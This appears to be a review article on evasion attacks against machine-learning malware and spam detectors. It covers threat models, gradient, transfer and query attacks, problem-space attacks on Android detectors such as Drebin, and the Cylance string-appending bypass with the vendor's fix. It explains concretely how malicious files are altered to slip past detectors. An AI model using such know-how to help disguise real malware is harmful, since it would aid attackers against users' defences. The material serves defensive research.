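# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning security systems: what published studies assumed, did and found

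## How attacks on security models work and how researchers describe the attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Computer security was one of the first fields to which it was applied, because spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion detectors block things that senders want to get through, so someone always has a reason to fool them. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it. In security, it is usually a malicious object that has to pass as harmless, and trying to get it past a trained model is called an *evasion attack*. The eight cases below concern malicious files, web pages and network traffic. Face recognition is another security use, and fraudsters have tried to fool it with masks and deepfakes.

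### How a learned detector reaches a verdict

Traditional antivirus software compares a file with a database of *signatures*, fixed patterns that mark known threats. The database covers only malware that analysts have already collected and confirmed, as Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, a survey of attacks on detectors for Windows programs. Developers turned to machine learning in the hope that a model trained on many known samples would also recognise new ones.

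To build such a detector, developers first gather malicious and harmless samples and label them, often using VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past nearly 70 antivirus engines, which do not always agree. They then convert every sample into *features*, a fixed list of numbers. Finally, they fit a model that turns the numbers into a score and choose a *threshold* at which the software flags the file.

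PDFrate, an online service for detecting malicious PDF documents, is a convenient example because its makers documented it well. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) explains that PDFrate reduced each document to 202 features, including the number of fonts, the length of the author's name and the position of certain keywords in the file. A thousand decision trees, each a branching series of learned tests, then classified the document, and its score was the share of trees that classified it as malicious.

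Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also blocks more harmless files. Because harmless files are far more common in ordinary use, even a small false positive rate blocks many of them. A mail service that scans a million clean attachments a day at a false positive rate of 0.5% blocks 5,000 of them. If altered malware scores well below the threshold, the defender can't lower the threshold enough to catch it without also blocking a lot of legitimate mail. A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false positive rate at which the researchers measured it.

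### Describing the attacker

An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model. A *poisoning attack* corrupts the data the model learns from. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

How much an attack should worry a defender depends on what the researchers assumed the attacker knows and can do. Researchers call these assumptions a *threat model*. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes one in terms of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, and applies it to malicious PDFs.

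Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker's goal was to get a malicious file past the classifier with the lowest score within reach, because a file just under the detection threshold would be caught if the defender lowered the threshold slightly. The attacker's knowledge could include the training data, the features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model itself, or the model's verdicts on files the attacker chose. Capability meant what the attacker could alter. The attacker could not change the training data, and could easily add objects to a PDF but could hardly remove any without corrupting the file. Strategy was the procedure that best served the goal within those limits, which Biggio and colleagues wrote as an optimisation problem.

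The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy meant to give the field a common vocabulary. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to disrupt a service, force wrong outputs (the goal of evasion attacks) or extract private information. The taxonomy lists six capabilities: control over the training data, its labels, the model, its source code, or the inputs at the time of use, and the ability to submit queries. Evasion requires control over the inputs, and some forms also require queries.

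Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge at three levels. A *white-box* attacker knows the whole model, a *black-box* attacker sees only its outputs, and a *grey-box* attacker is anywhere in between, for instance knowing the features but never having seen the trained model. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a commercial product, but Vassilev and colleagues justify the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case.

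These labels are coarse. Šrndić and Laskov instead considered separately whether the attacker had good knowledge of the features, the training data and the learning algorithm, which gives eight combinations instead of the usual three. They tested only the four in which the attacker knew the features, because they knew of no technique for the others. "Black-box" can also describe a service that returns a precise score for every submission, one that returns only a verdict, or one that returns nothing the sender can observe.

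### Gradient, transfer and query attacks

An attacker who has the model can compute its *gradient*, a list of slopes showing how fast the score rises or falls as each feature changes. A gradient attack starts with the features of a malicious file, changes them slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. If a step goes outside the changes that the threat model permits, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted point. The method requires a score that varies smoothly, as in neural networks and support vector machines (models that separate two classes with the widest possible margin). It does not apply directly to decision trees, whose output jumps from one value to another.

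Going downhill can end in the wrong place. Far from any training data a model's score is more or less arbitrary, and it may also be flat, so that the slopes are close to zero and the attack stalls. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the quantity that the attacker minimises:

F(x) = g(x) − λ · p(x | harmless)

Here g(x) is the model's score for the features x, p is an estimate of how densely known harmless files are clustered around x, and λ sets the weight of the second term. When λ is zero, the attacker only seeks a low score. With a larger λ, the attacker also favors files that resemble legitimate ones. The paper's term for this is mimicry.

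Their experiment shows why the mimicry term matters. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, represented each by counts of about 100 keywords, and held the false positive rate at 0.5%. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. A linear support vector machine missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks resisted the plain gradient attack much better, mostly because they had flat regions where it could not get started. They failed far more often when the mimicry term was added, so a detector's resistance to one attack may only reflect the weakness of that attack.

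An attacker without access to the model can use a *transfer attack*, which involves training a substitute, or *surrogate model*, on similar data, if possible with labels assigned by the target, then running a gradient attack against the surrogate and submitting the result to the target. Biggio and colleagues trained the surrogate on only 100 samples, a fifth as many as in the original training set, and evasion was only slightly less likely than with full knowledge. Transfer works because models that learn the same task tend to have similar boundaries between the classes. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, how well it works depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. The method appeals to attackers because it is discreet, since all the trial and error happens offline.

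In a *query attack*, the attacker works by trial and error on the target itself. If the service returns scores, the attacker can change an input slightly, see how the score changes, and use this to estimate the slopes without access to the model. If it returns only verdicts, the attacker can find a point where the verdict flips and search along that boundary. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A researcher with an open interface can easily send that many, but a service may limit submissions or detect a long run of near-identical files. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes hybrid attacks that prepare an example on a surrogate and then refine it with a few queries to the target.

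### The laboratory formulation, and what "small" means

Most research on adversarial examples starts from one mathematical problem. Write x for the original input, d for the change and f for the model's verdict. The task is:

find the smallest d such that f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

Finding the smallest change requires a measure of size, called a *norm*. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all features, ℓ∞ takes the largest single one, and ℓ0 counts how many features changed. Researchers often fix a budget ε and ask whether any change with a norm of at most ε alters the verdict. Biggio and colleagues also used a budget, but they looked for the lowest score within it, in line with their attacker's wish for a margin.

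This set-up makes sense for images. A pixel is a number in a fixed range, and a picture looks the same to a person if every pixel changes by a tiny amount. The norm therefore serves as a proxy for human perception. If a change to a picture of a cat stays within the budget, the picture still shows a cat, and a model that now gives a different answer is clearly wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain why this reasoning fails for records in a table. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application alters a single field, the smallest possible ℓ0 change, but the record now describes a different applicant, whom the bank may rightly refuse.

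Limiting the numerical size of a change serves no purpose with malware, because nobody judges a program by looking at its bytes. The attacker needs a file that still loads, runs and does its damage. Ling and colleagues call these requirements format-preserving, executability-preserving and maliciousness-preserving. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it meets any of them. Altering one byte of an instruction can crash a program, but a large change to certain stretches at the end of a program file may not affect how it runs, because Windows never loads those stretches into memory.

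Suppose a detector computes the score 2a + b − 0.5c and flags any input that scores 3 or more. Here a and b count operations that a malicious program needs, while c counts icons, which are more common in harmless programs. A malicious program with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0 scores 4 + 1 = 5, so the attacker has to lower its score by more than 2 to avoid detection.

In the laboratory formulation the attacker may move in any direction. The quickest way down runs against the slopes (2, 1, −0.5), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 0.25) = √5.25, or about 2.29. The distance to the threshold is therefore 2/√5.25, about 0.87. Most of the move consists in lowering a:

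| Move | Change in (a, b, c) | New score | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the threshold | (−0.76, −0.38, +0.19) | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| Lower a alone | (−1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 1 |
| Add whole icons, leave a and b as they are | (0, 0, +5) | 2.5 | 5 |

The first two moves end exactly on the threshold, so a real attacker would go slightly further. No program contains 1.24 operations or 0.19 of an icon, and a program that loses operations it needs no longer does its job. If a and b must stay fixed and c can grow only in whole steps, adding four icons lowers the score to exactly 3, which the detector still flags, and adding a fifth lowers it to 2.5. This feasible change is nearly six times as long as the "smallest" one.

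Here, a test with a budget of 1 would report a successful attack that corresponds to no working program, and it would miss the five icons, which an attacker could add in a minute.

The measure of size also determines which attack looks best. Lowd and Meek (2005) proved in *Adversarial Learning* that when size is a weighted sum of the changes and the features are continuous, the smallest attack that gets past a linear filter changes a single feature, the one with the most influence relative to its weight. In the example, with equal weights, lowering a alone gives a total of 1, while the "shortest" path gives 1.33. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already assigned a separate penalty to changing each feature, and their attacker changed a message only if the total penalty was lower than the gain from getting it through. If the penalties reflect effort,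 adding icons is a much better attack than rewriting the malicious code, because adding an icon takes almost no work and rewriting the code may take days.

### From spam filters to PDFrate

That work on prices came out of the fight over spam. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, looked at the tricks spammers were trying against filters that learn from word frequencies. He saw only two ways to get past such filters, which were to add words typical of honest mail or to use fewer words typical of spam. His own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam at that point. A few months later, the filter author John Graham-Cumming showed how to choose the added words systematically. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself one message 10,000 times with different random words added. He used the copies that got through to train a second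 filter, which helped him find the most effective additions. Today this would be called a query attack combined with a surrogate model.

Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest between a classifier and an adversary as a game. They worked out the easiest way for the adversary to disguise spam from a standard filter, then built a filter that anticipates that disguise. In their experiments, the new filter could do much better than the standard one. They assumed that both players knew everything about each other, which they thought unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek dropped this assumption a year later. Their adversary had one message that the filter blocked and one that it passed, and could test others on the filter. By changing one message step by step into the other, the adversary finds a feature whose change flips the filter's decision, and can then measure the remaining features against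 it. Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear filters with continuous features, the number of queries stays manageable as the number of features grows. They still assumed that the adversary knew the features and could produce a message with any combination of them.

These early attacks applied to linear models and a few other simple ones. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues extended evasion to non-linear classifiers with the gradient method. The same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to fool deep neural networks that classify images, and coined the term "adversarial example". Vassilev and colleagues treat the two as independent discoveries, while *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF detectors, gives priority to Biggio and colleagues. The image work had more influence on the field's vocabulary and on its habit of measuring attacks by a norm.

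Biggio and colleagues had attacked classifiers that they trained themselves. Šrndić and Laskov used the same method, and a simpler one, against PDFrate as it ran online. They could reconstruct 135 of its 202 features from published descriptions and influence 68 of them, though they could only increase 33 of those. PDFrate searched the raw bytes of a file for patterns, whereas a PDF reader follows the document's internal index, so content that the reader skips could still change the features. The simpler attack, mimicry, copied the feature values of a harmless document as far as possible. For each malicious file, the attackers tried imitating 30 harmless documents offline and submitted only the best result.

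The attacks on PDFrate started from 100 malicious files that were already in its training data, which should have made evasion harder. Before the attacks, all but three files had a score of 100%. Afterwards the median score was between 28% and 42%, depending on the attack and on what the attackers knew, and an independent analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. Extra knowledge helped less than one might expect. When the attackers knew only the features and used a surrogate model trained on other data, the gradient attack still lowered the median to about a third, although the surrogate classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. The best attack, which used PDFrate's own training data and learning algorithm, lowered it to 28%.

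Without the training data, the attackers could not reliably predict how PDFrate would score their altered files. In one test, their local copy of the classifier gave the files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. With the original training data, the medians were 29% and 28%, respectively.

PDFrate was an easy target in some respects. It was a research service with published features, the model under attack was never retrained, and it returned an exact score when a verdict would have been enough. Šrndić and Laskov chose it partly for these weaknesses and noted that better-known malware detectors used features that were secret or much harder to control.

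Its designers had nevertheless considered an attacker who replaces the most informative features with random values typical of harmless files, and had proposed adding samples altered in this way to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this defence worked against that attack. Against their own mimicry attack, the defended classifier's accuracy fell below 10% and recovered only when they also trained it on mimicry samples, so a defender would have to anticipate the attack.

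The attack that the designers had feared worked mostly in the *feature space*, the lists of numbers on which a model computes. It did severe damage to the classifier when Šrndić and Laskov changed the numbers directly, but it hardly worked when they tried to produce actual PDFs with those numbers, in the *problem space* of real objects. They could modify only five of the ten most important features, and changing one affected others. For example, a longer author name makes the file bigger, which shifts the relative position of everything in it. Their own gradient attack had the same problem. For one document, it produced a target file size of −426,760 bytes and a PDF version of −4, so they had to settle for the nearest file that could exist.

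## Android malware: changing real apps instead of feature values

A list of features that fools an Android malware detector may describe a file that cannot exist, the same problem Šrndić and Laskov faced with PDFs. The first Android studies avoided this problem because they did not build the files.

An Android app comes as a compressed archive, called an APK, that holds compiled code, resources such as images and text, and a *manifest* that declares the app's parts and the permissions it requests. Attacks have usually targeted Drebin, a detector that Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014. Without running the app, Drebin checks which items from a very long list occur in it, such as the permission to send text messages, a particular web address or the name of a screen. It records a 1 for each item present and a 0 for each item absent. A linear support vector machine, which has learned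 a weight for every item, then adds up the weights of the items present and flags the app if the total is too high.

### Flipping entries in a list

In theory, such a model is easy to attack by flipping the entries with the most influence. Scano, Soi and colleagues point out in *DroidBreaker* (2026) that Grosse and colleagues (2017) and Demontis and colleagues (2017) tested Android detectors by changing feature values without producing the corresponding apps. When Scano's team repeated the Demontis attack, flipping one entry was enough, on average, to get malware past Drebin. Demontis and colleagues had also proposed SecSVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that no single entry counts for much. Evading SecSVM took 6.2 flipped entries on average.

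These figures are weak evidence about real malware, because removing an item can break the app and many items cannot be added on their own. Nobody can check for either problem without an app to install. Grosse and colleagues had tried to stay realistic by changing at most 20 features, each corresponding to a single line in the manifest. The objection was that a defender can easily find and delete a permission that no code uses, or a declared component that does not exist.

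Some researchers still change feature values instead of real apps. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) describes an attack that uses two language-model agents. One alters an app's Drebin features, and the other analyses the result and explains what to try next. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes both feature-space and problem-space attacks as preserving what the malware does. For a feature-space attack this can only be an assumption, because a list of feature values can't be run to check it.

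### From an app to its features, and back

Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) developed a framework for what an attack on real objects has to achieve. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) expanded it in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*.

If z is an app and φ is the procedure that extracts its features, then x = φ(z) is the list of features the model receives. For software, φ usually has no inverse, so there is no general method for building an app with exactly the desired features, and such an app may not exist. φ is usually not differentiable either, because an item is either present or absent. A gradient can therefore show which features to change but not how to change the program. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) met the same obstacle with Windows programs in *How to Train your Antivirus*.

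The attacker therefore looks for a sequence of changes T to the app itself. Pierazzi and colleagues require four things of it:

- *Available transformations*: T consists only of changes that the attacker can make to a real app.
- *Preserved semantics*: the altered app T(z) still behaves like z, as judged by a set of tests that the researchers must specify.
- *Robustness to preprocessing*: the changes survive any clean-up the defender is likely to carry out before classification, such as removing dead code. If A is such a clean-up step, then A(T(z)) = T(z).
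- *Plausibility*: on inspection, the result looks like a genuine app.

The extended version calls the third constraint "absent artifacts". With all four in place, the attack becomes:

minimise f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η), over all T that satisfy the four constraints

Here f is the detector's score for the malicious class, δ is the feature change the attacker wanted, and η contains the *side-effect features*, which change only because the app must remain valid and working.

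Pierazzi and colleagues proved two results about when such an attack exists. First, it can succeed only if an attack on the feature values alone succeeds within the limits the four constraints place on those values. A feature-space experiment can therefore rule out an attack but cannot show that one is feasible. Second, the attack exists if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker knows how to set any feature to any permitted value without changing the rest. Pixels in a digital image can be set this way fairly well, so research on images could ignore the difference between changing feature values and changing the real object.

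### What comes along with a harmless component

Suppose a detector flags every app with a score above zero, and a malicious app scores 1.0. The attacker finds that a weather screen, common in harmless apps, has a weight of −1.5. Adding it should lower the score to −0.5.

But adding the screen also adds the web address of a forecast service (−0.2), permission to read the phone's location (+0.9) and a call to a function that reads the device's identifier (+0.4). Together, the four items lower the score by only 0.4, to 0.6, and the detector still flags the app. If the malware already had the location permission, that entry would not change, and the same screen would lower the score by 1.3, to −0.3. Whether a component helps therefore depends on what the app already contains.

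Pierazzi and colleagues considered it generally infeasible to calculate such effects in advance, so they inserted each candidate piece of code into a nearly empty app and recorded which features appeared.

### The attack on Drebin and SecSVM

Pierazzi and colleagues' attack adds code from harmless apps to malware. It finds features in real apps that Drebin associates with harmless software, and copies each one together with the code it depends on. It adds enough of these pieces to bring the malware's score below the detection threshold. The malware's own code stays in place. The added code sits behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, so it should never execute. The condition is hard for an analysis program to resolve, so a defender cannot simply remove the dead code. The researchers relied on the added code being real to make the modified app plausible. They also rejected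 any piece that would add more than one permission, or a permission that Android lists as dangerous.

Pierazzi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned weights, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, including 17,625 malicious ones. They labelled an app malicious if at least four VirusTotal engines flagged it, and harmless if none did. They trained the detectors on a random two-thirds of the apps and attacked only malware that the detectors caught in the remaining third. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in that third, Drebin caught 5,330 and SecSVM, the hardened detector, caught 4,108. SecSVM therefore missed 31% of the malware before anyone had altered it, compared with 10% for Drebin.

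Every altered app that the software managed to produce evaded its detector, even when the attackers aimed for a score well inside the range of harmless apps instead of just below the threshold. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

The 100% evasion rate excludes apps on which the code-transplanting software crashed. The software ran successfully on between 73.3% and 89.5% of all the apps tried, depending on the detector and the target score. Those are the evasion rates if crashes count as failed attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bugs in a research prototype. Excluding them is fair when testing whether the attack is possible in principle, but an attacker would have to deal with the bugs too.

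SecSVM forced the attack to change more features than Drebin did, but the apps altered to evade the two systems differed little in overall statistics. When an attacker inserts whole blocks of code, a defence that doubles the number of features to be changed may add hardly any work.

### Did the apps still work?

Pierazzi and colleagues installed the altered apps on an emulator and started them. This smoke test, as they called it, shows only that an app is not fundamentally broken. They based their claim that the malware still performed its malicious functions on the design, because the borrowed code was never supposed to run.

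Scano and colleagues ran the published attack code on 100 malicious apps. It produced only four altered apps against Drebin and none against SecSVM, and none of the four ran. The transplanting software could not handle the always-false condition, and it added unnecessary classes that Android would not load. After Scano and colleagues fixed both faults, all 100 apps built, and all 50 that they tried ran without crashing.

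They then ran the original and altered versions of each app on a real phone, using a program to operate the screens, and recorded the apps' calls to security-relevant system functions. An altered app passed if it made all the monitored calls that the original had made. They applied the same checks to their own attack, DroidBreaker, and to two others, ADE (Li and Li, 2020) and the black-box attack AdvDroidZero (He and colleagues, 2023).

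| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without errors | Made the same calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as published | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, first fault repaired | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, both faults repaired | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE (apps released by its makers) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
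| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The text of the paper gives 38 instead of 32 for the repaired attack. Either way, between a quarter and just over a third of the apps behaved differently after gaining code that was never meant to run. Scano and colleagues suspect that the changes came from the always-false conditions, which do run.

The first row is weaker evidence against the 2020 study than it looks, because the apps may have started in 2020. Old research software often stops working, and the attack code depends on particular versions of several Android tools. The retest also used a physical phone with Android 11, while the original used an emulator. The third row matters more, because those apps passed the kind of check that earlier studies had used and some still failed the stricter one. The stricter check is also limited, because each run lasted four minutes and malware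 that waits for a remote command might do nothing in that time, before or after the attack.

In the retest, the repaired attack was meant to change an average of 5.0 features against Drebin but changed 20.7, because the software imported additional code that the measurements in the nearly empty app had missed. Against SecSVM, it was meant to change 13.3 features and changed 26.6. The apps also grew by 24%.

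DroidBreaker avoids most of this by adding single items instead of whole blocks, and by disguising items already in the app. Scano and colleagues also handle side effects differently, using a table E with a row for each feature and a column for each possible change to the app. An entry is 1 where the change adds the feature, −1 where it hides it and 0 where it does nothing. If x is the app's original features and t lists the changes the attacker makes, the new features are x + Et, with values above 1 set to 1 and values below 0 set to 0. For a linear detector with weights w, the effect of each change on the score is its entry in wᵀE. The weather screen's column would contain four 1s and give −0.4 for an app with none of those items, so the attacker would know beforehand that adding the screen is a poor choice.

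Pierazzi and colleagues had doubted that anyone could build such a table, even for Drebin. Scano and colleagues found that they could build one by matching strings, because Drebin's features are mostly names that appear literally in the app. With full knowledge of both detectors, DroidBreaker evaded them every time and needed no more feature changes than the attack that only altered feature values. String matching may not be enough for detectors with more abstract features.

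### Attackers who do not know the model

In their black-box experiments, Scano and colleagues let the attacker submit an altered app and see its score up to 40 times. DroidBreaker uses the first six submissions to find out which kinds of component matter, then combines and mutates promising sets of changes.

The researchers tested DroidBreaker on two collections of apps, attacking 100 detected malicious apps for each detector. On apps from 2018, it evaded four detectors at an average rate of 96% within 10 queries. On apps from 2020 to 2022, with three detectors, the average was 85%. AdvDroidZero reached 84% on the older apps with all 40 queries, but only 31% on the newer ones. These rates count every app that evaded the detector, whether or not it still worked. After adjusting for the share of apps that made the same calls as before, the rates on the newer apps were 17% to 19% for AdvDroidZero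 and 78% to 88% for DroidBreaker, depending on the detector.

DroidBreaker altered about nine components per app when the attacker had the model and over 300 when the attacker did not, but the two experiments also allowed different numbers of changes. The black-box attacker still received an exact score after each attempt, as Šrndić and Laskov did from PDFrate. Even without an attack, Drebin missed 23% of the malware among the newer apps.

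Other studies have attacked detectors that examine an app's *function call graph* (a map of which functions call which others) instead of lists of items. Adding a line to the manifest does not change this graph. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection*, introduced BagAmmo, which assumes the attacker has incomplete knowledge of the features and evolves several populations of altered graphs side by side. They tested it on more than 44,000 apps and 32 target models and reported an average evasion rate above 99.9% against three types of detector.

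*FCGHunter* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attacks such detectors to test how robust they are. Its program first finds the parts of the graph connected with malicious behaviour, which narrows the search. It then combines and mutates changes while tracking how they depend on one another, since a change that relies on a missing function would make the graph invalid. It chooses which graphs to develop further partly by how each change moved the detector's features. Across 40 combinations of features and models, the average evasion rate was 87.9%. On one combination, earlier attacks either did not apply or succeeded at most 11% of the time, while FCGHunter evaded detection every time.

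The two studies used different sets of targets, so BagAmmo's higher average does not show that it is the better attack. Scano and colleagues also found no public code for BagAmmo or its functionality test, so outsiders cannot easily run the kind of check on it that changed the assessment of Pierazzi's attack.

### Commercial scanners and app stores

Scano and colleagues also submitted altered apps to VirusTotal, allowing 10 queries per app and using the number of engines that flagged it as the score. On average, 27% of about 70 engines detected the original malware and 13% detected the altered version.

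Part of this drop had nothing to do with machine learning. Android requires a valid digital signature on every app, so anyone who alters an app has to sign it again, and this alone changes the file's fingerprint. Re-signing the malware without any other change lowered detection to 22%, which was over a third of the total effect. The altered apps still triggered about nine engines on average, enough for an app to count as malware under the labelling rule that Pierazzi and colleagues used.

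Neither study modelled an app store. A store could run the app before accepting it and investigate the account that uploaded it, and an attacker who had evaded one static detector would still have to pass both checks. Pierazzi and colleagues limited their attack to detectors based on static analysis. Scano and colleagues leave to future work detectors that observe behaviour, as well as defences that limit queries or track earlier submissions.

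The two groups also disagree about what counts as a realistic attack. Scano and colleagues would drop two of the four constraints, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing. They argue that plausibility is unnecessary because malware has to fool a detector, not an analyst, and that Pierazzi and colleagues never asked any analysts whether the modified apps looked genuine. As for preprocessing, they say that no machine-learning malware detector carries out the clean-up this constraint guards against, and that dead code is hard to find reliably.

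DroidBreaker's case for dropping the plausibility constraint is reasonable, at least where no person looks at the app. Dropping the other constraint is riskier. The results fairly describe the detectors tested but may not hold for later versions, since Pierazzi and colleagues had warned that defenders usually remove easily faked features first when they improve a model. They had also avoided disguising code, because antivirus companies often treat the disguise itself as a sign of malware. DroidBreaker relies partly on such disguises, and its success on VirusTotal suggests that many engines did not treat them that way.

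Pierazzi and colleagues considered a *monotonic* classifier, in which an additional feature can only raise the malware score, as a defence against attacks that add harmless material. Adding a weather screen, for example, would then not help the attacker. In earlier tests on Windows malware, such classifiers detected 13% less malware on average and produced many false positives, and an attacker might respond by moving a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app. Cortellazzi and colleagues have since examined adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training data. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) applies a related approach to call-graph detectors, using language models to rewrite app code so that the detector learns to recognise a malware family in more than one form.

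## Windows antivirus: commercial products and a research copy of their layers

Most of the Android studies attacked one detector at a time. Antivirus software for Windows usually combines several, so a file that evades one may still be caught by another. This also makes tests on products hard to interpret, because products rarely show which detector caught a file.

### Three layers in order of cost

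Vendors keep the design of their products secret, so outsiders have to infer it from white papers and documentation. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as three layers. The product first compares a file with its signatures and with an *allowlist*, a list of fingerprints of harmless programs. If nothing matches, a static model classifies the file from its contents. If that result is inconclusive, the product runs the file in isolation and a dynamic model classifies its behaviour.

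Matching signatures takes hundredths of a second per file. In the experiments of Ponte and colleagues, extracting the features for the static model took about 0.26 seconds, and running a program in an emulator (software that imitates a Windows computer) took about 8.1 seconds. Sending 1,000 files through all three layers would therefore take about two hours and 20 minutes. If signatures are enough to classify 130 files and the static model is enough for another 800, only 70 need the emulator and the total falls to about 13 minutes. These shares are close to what the researchers measured in their faster set-ups.

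The layers also fail in different ways. Signatures miss new malware, and a static model cannot analyze code that a program downloads or unpacks only when it runs. A dynamic model can, unless the malware detects the test environment and stays inactive until the time limit expires. Harmless and malicious programs also often behave alike. On their own, dynamic models are currently less accurate than static ones, even though they use the most resources of any layer.

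### The Cylance case

On 18 July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes a way to get most malware past the model in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product then known for relying on machine learning. The product stored the whole model, encrypted, on the customer's computer. The researchers worked out how the software used the model and could then obtain an exact score for any file, from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless).

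The model reduced each program to 7,000 features. A neural network converted these to 256 numbers, then to another 256, and finally to a single score. A second mechanism could override that score if a program closely resembled one of a few dozen groups that the developers had singled out. Skylight Cyber guessed that the developers had added this mechanism to correct the model's mistakes. One group was named after a popular online game, and its researchers suspected that the model itself might also be biased towards files resembling that game.

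Many of the features depended on which text strings a file contained, whether or not the program used them. When the researchers added strings from the game to Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, its score rose from −852 to 999. They then tried the method on 384 malicious files, and 88.54% passed as harmless. They also ran altered hacking tools on computers protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped the tools.

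Skylight Cyber's researchers had almost white-box knowledge, but they did not calculate gradients and said they were not AI experts. They only needed to find a group of influential features that were easy to change.

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, described the problem in vulnerability note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The note gives two success rates, about 85% from the researchers and 50% from Cylance's own tests. The attack took little effort because it did not require rewriting the malware. The day after the note appeared, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), from the US government agency CISA, directed users of the product to it.

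In its note, the CERT Coordination Center classified the flaw as over-reliance on specific details, a common weakness in machine learning, and expected no easy solution. It predicted that attackers could still exploit the features left after a repair. It inferred this from other fields, where researchers had deceived similar neural networks used for face recognition and for vision in self-driving cars. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder.

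BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed that the bypass was "universal" and said it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company announced a three-part fix on 21 July. It added anti-tampering checks to the feature-extraction software, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate.

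In September, BlackBerry announced in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that the testing firm SE Labs had tried the original technique and some others on widespread malware, and that the latest version of CylancePROTECT had detected every altered file. BlackBerry had requested the test and did not give the number of files in its announcement. A day later, Skylight Cyber wrote that it could still bypass the home edition but could not check the business edition. Both statements can be true because SE Labs tested only the business edition. If they are, home users were still exposed seven weeks after the disclosure.

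The case is weaker evidence about products that also rely on other methods. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight's Ashkenazy said that the risk depended on how much weight a product gave to its AI model, and that Symantec and Trend Micro gave it too little to be at risk. Skylight Cyber and the CERT Coordination Center both recommended keeping signatures and other traditional methods alongside machine learning.

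### Why harmless additions change the verdict

A Windows program file consists of headers, which describe how Windows should load it, and sections, which hold its code and data. *Padding* attacks add bytes after the last section, and *section injection* adds a new section that the program never uses. Both leave the original instructions in place, so the program should run as before.

A static model, however, usually describes the file as a whole. Its features may include how often each byte value occurs, how many strings there are and how large the sections are. Malware often contains compressed or encrypted data. If such data makes up 150 KB of a 200 KB program, its share is 75%. Adding 400 KB of ordinary text lowers that share to 25% without changing the malicious part. The added material can also count as evidence itself, as the strings from the game did.

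GAMMA, an attack that Luca Demetrio and colleagues published in 2021, takes its additions from harmless programs. It tries several combinations, keeps those that lower the score most, and combines and mutates them to produce the next set. The quantity it minimises is:

score(x + s) + λ · size(s)

Here x is the malicious program, s is the added content and λ determines how heavily size counts against an addition. Ponte and colleagues used λ = 10⁻⁷. With size in bytes, adding a megabyte is then worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than 0.1. GAMMA needs scores but no gradients, so it also works on decision trees.

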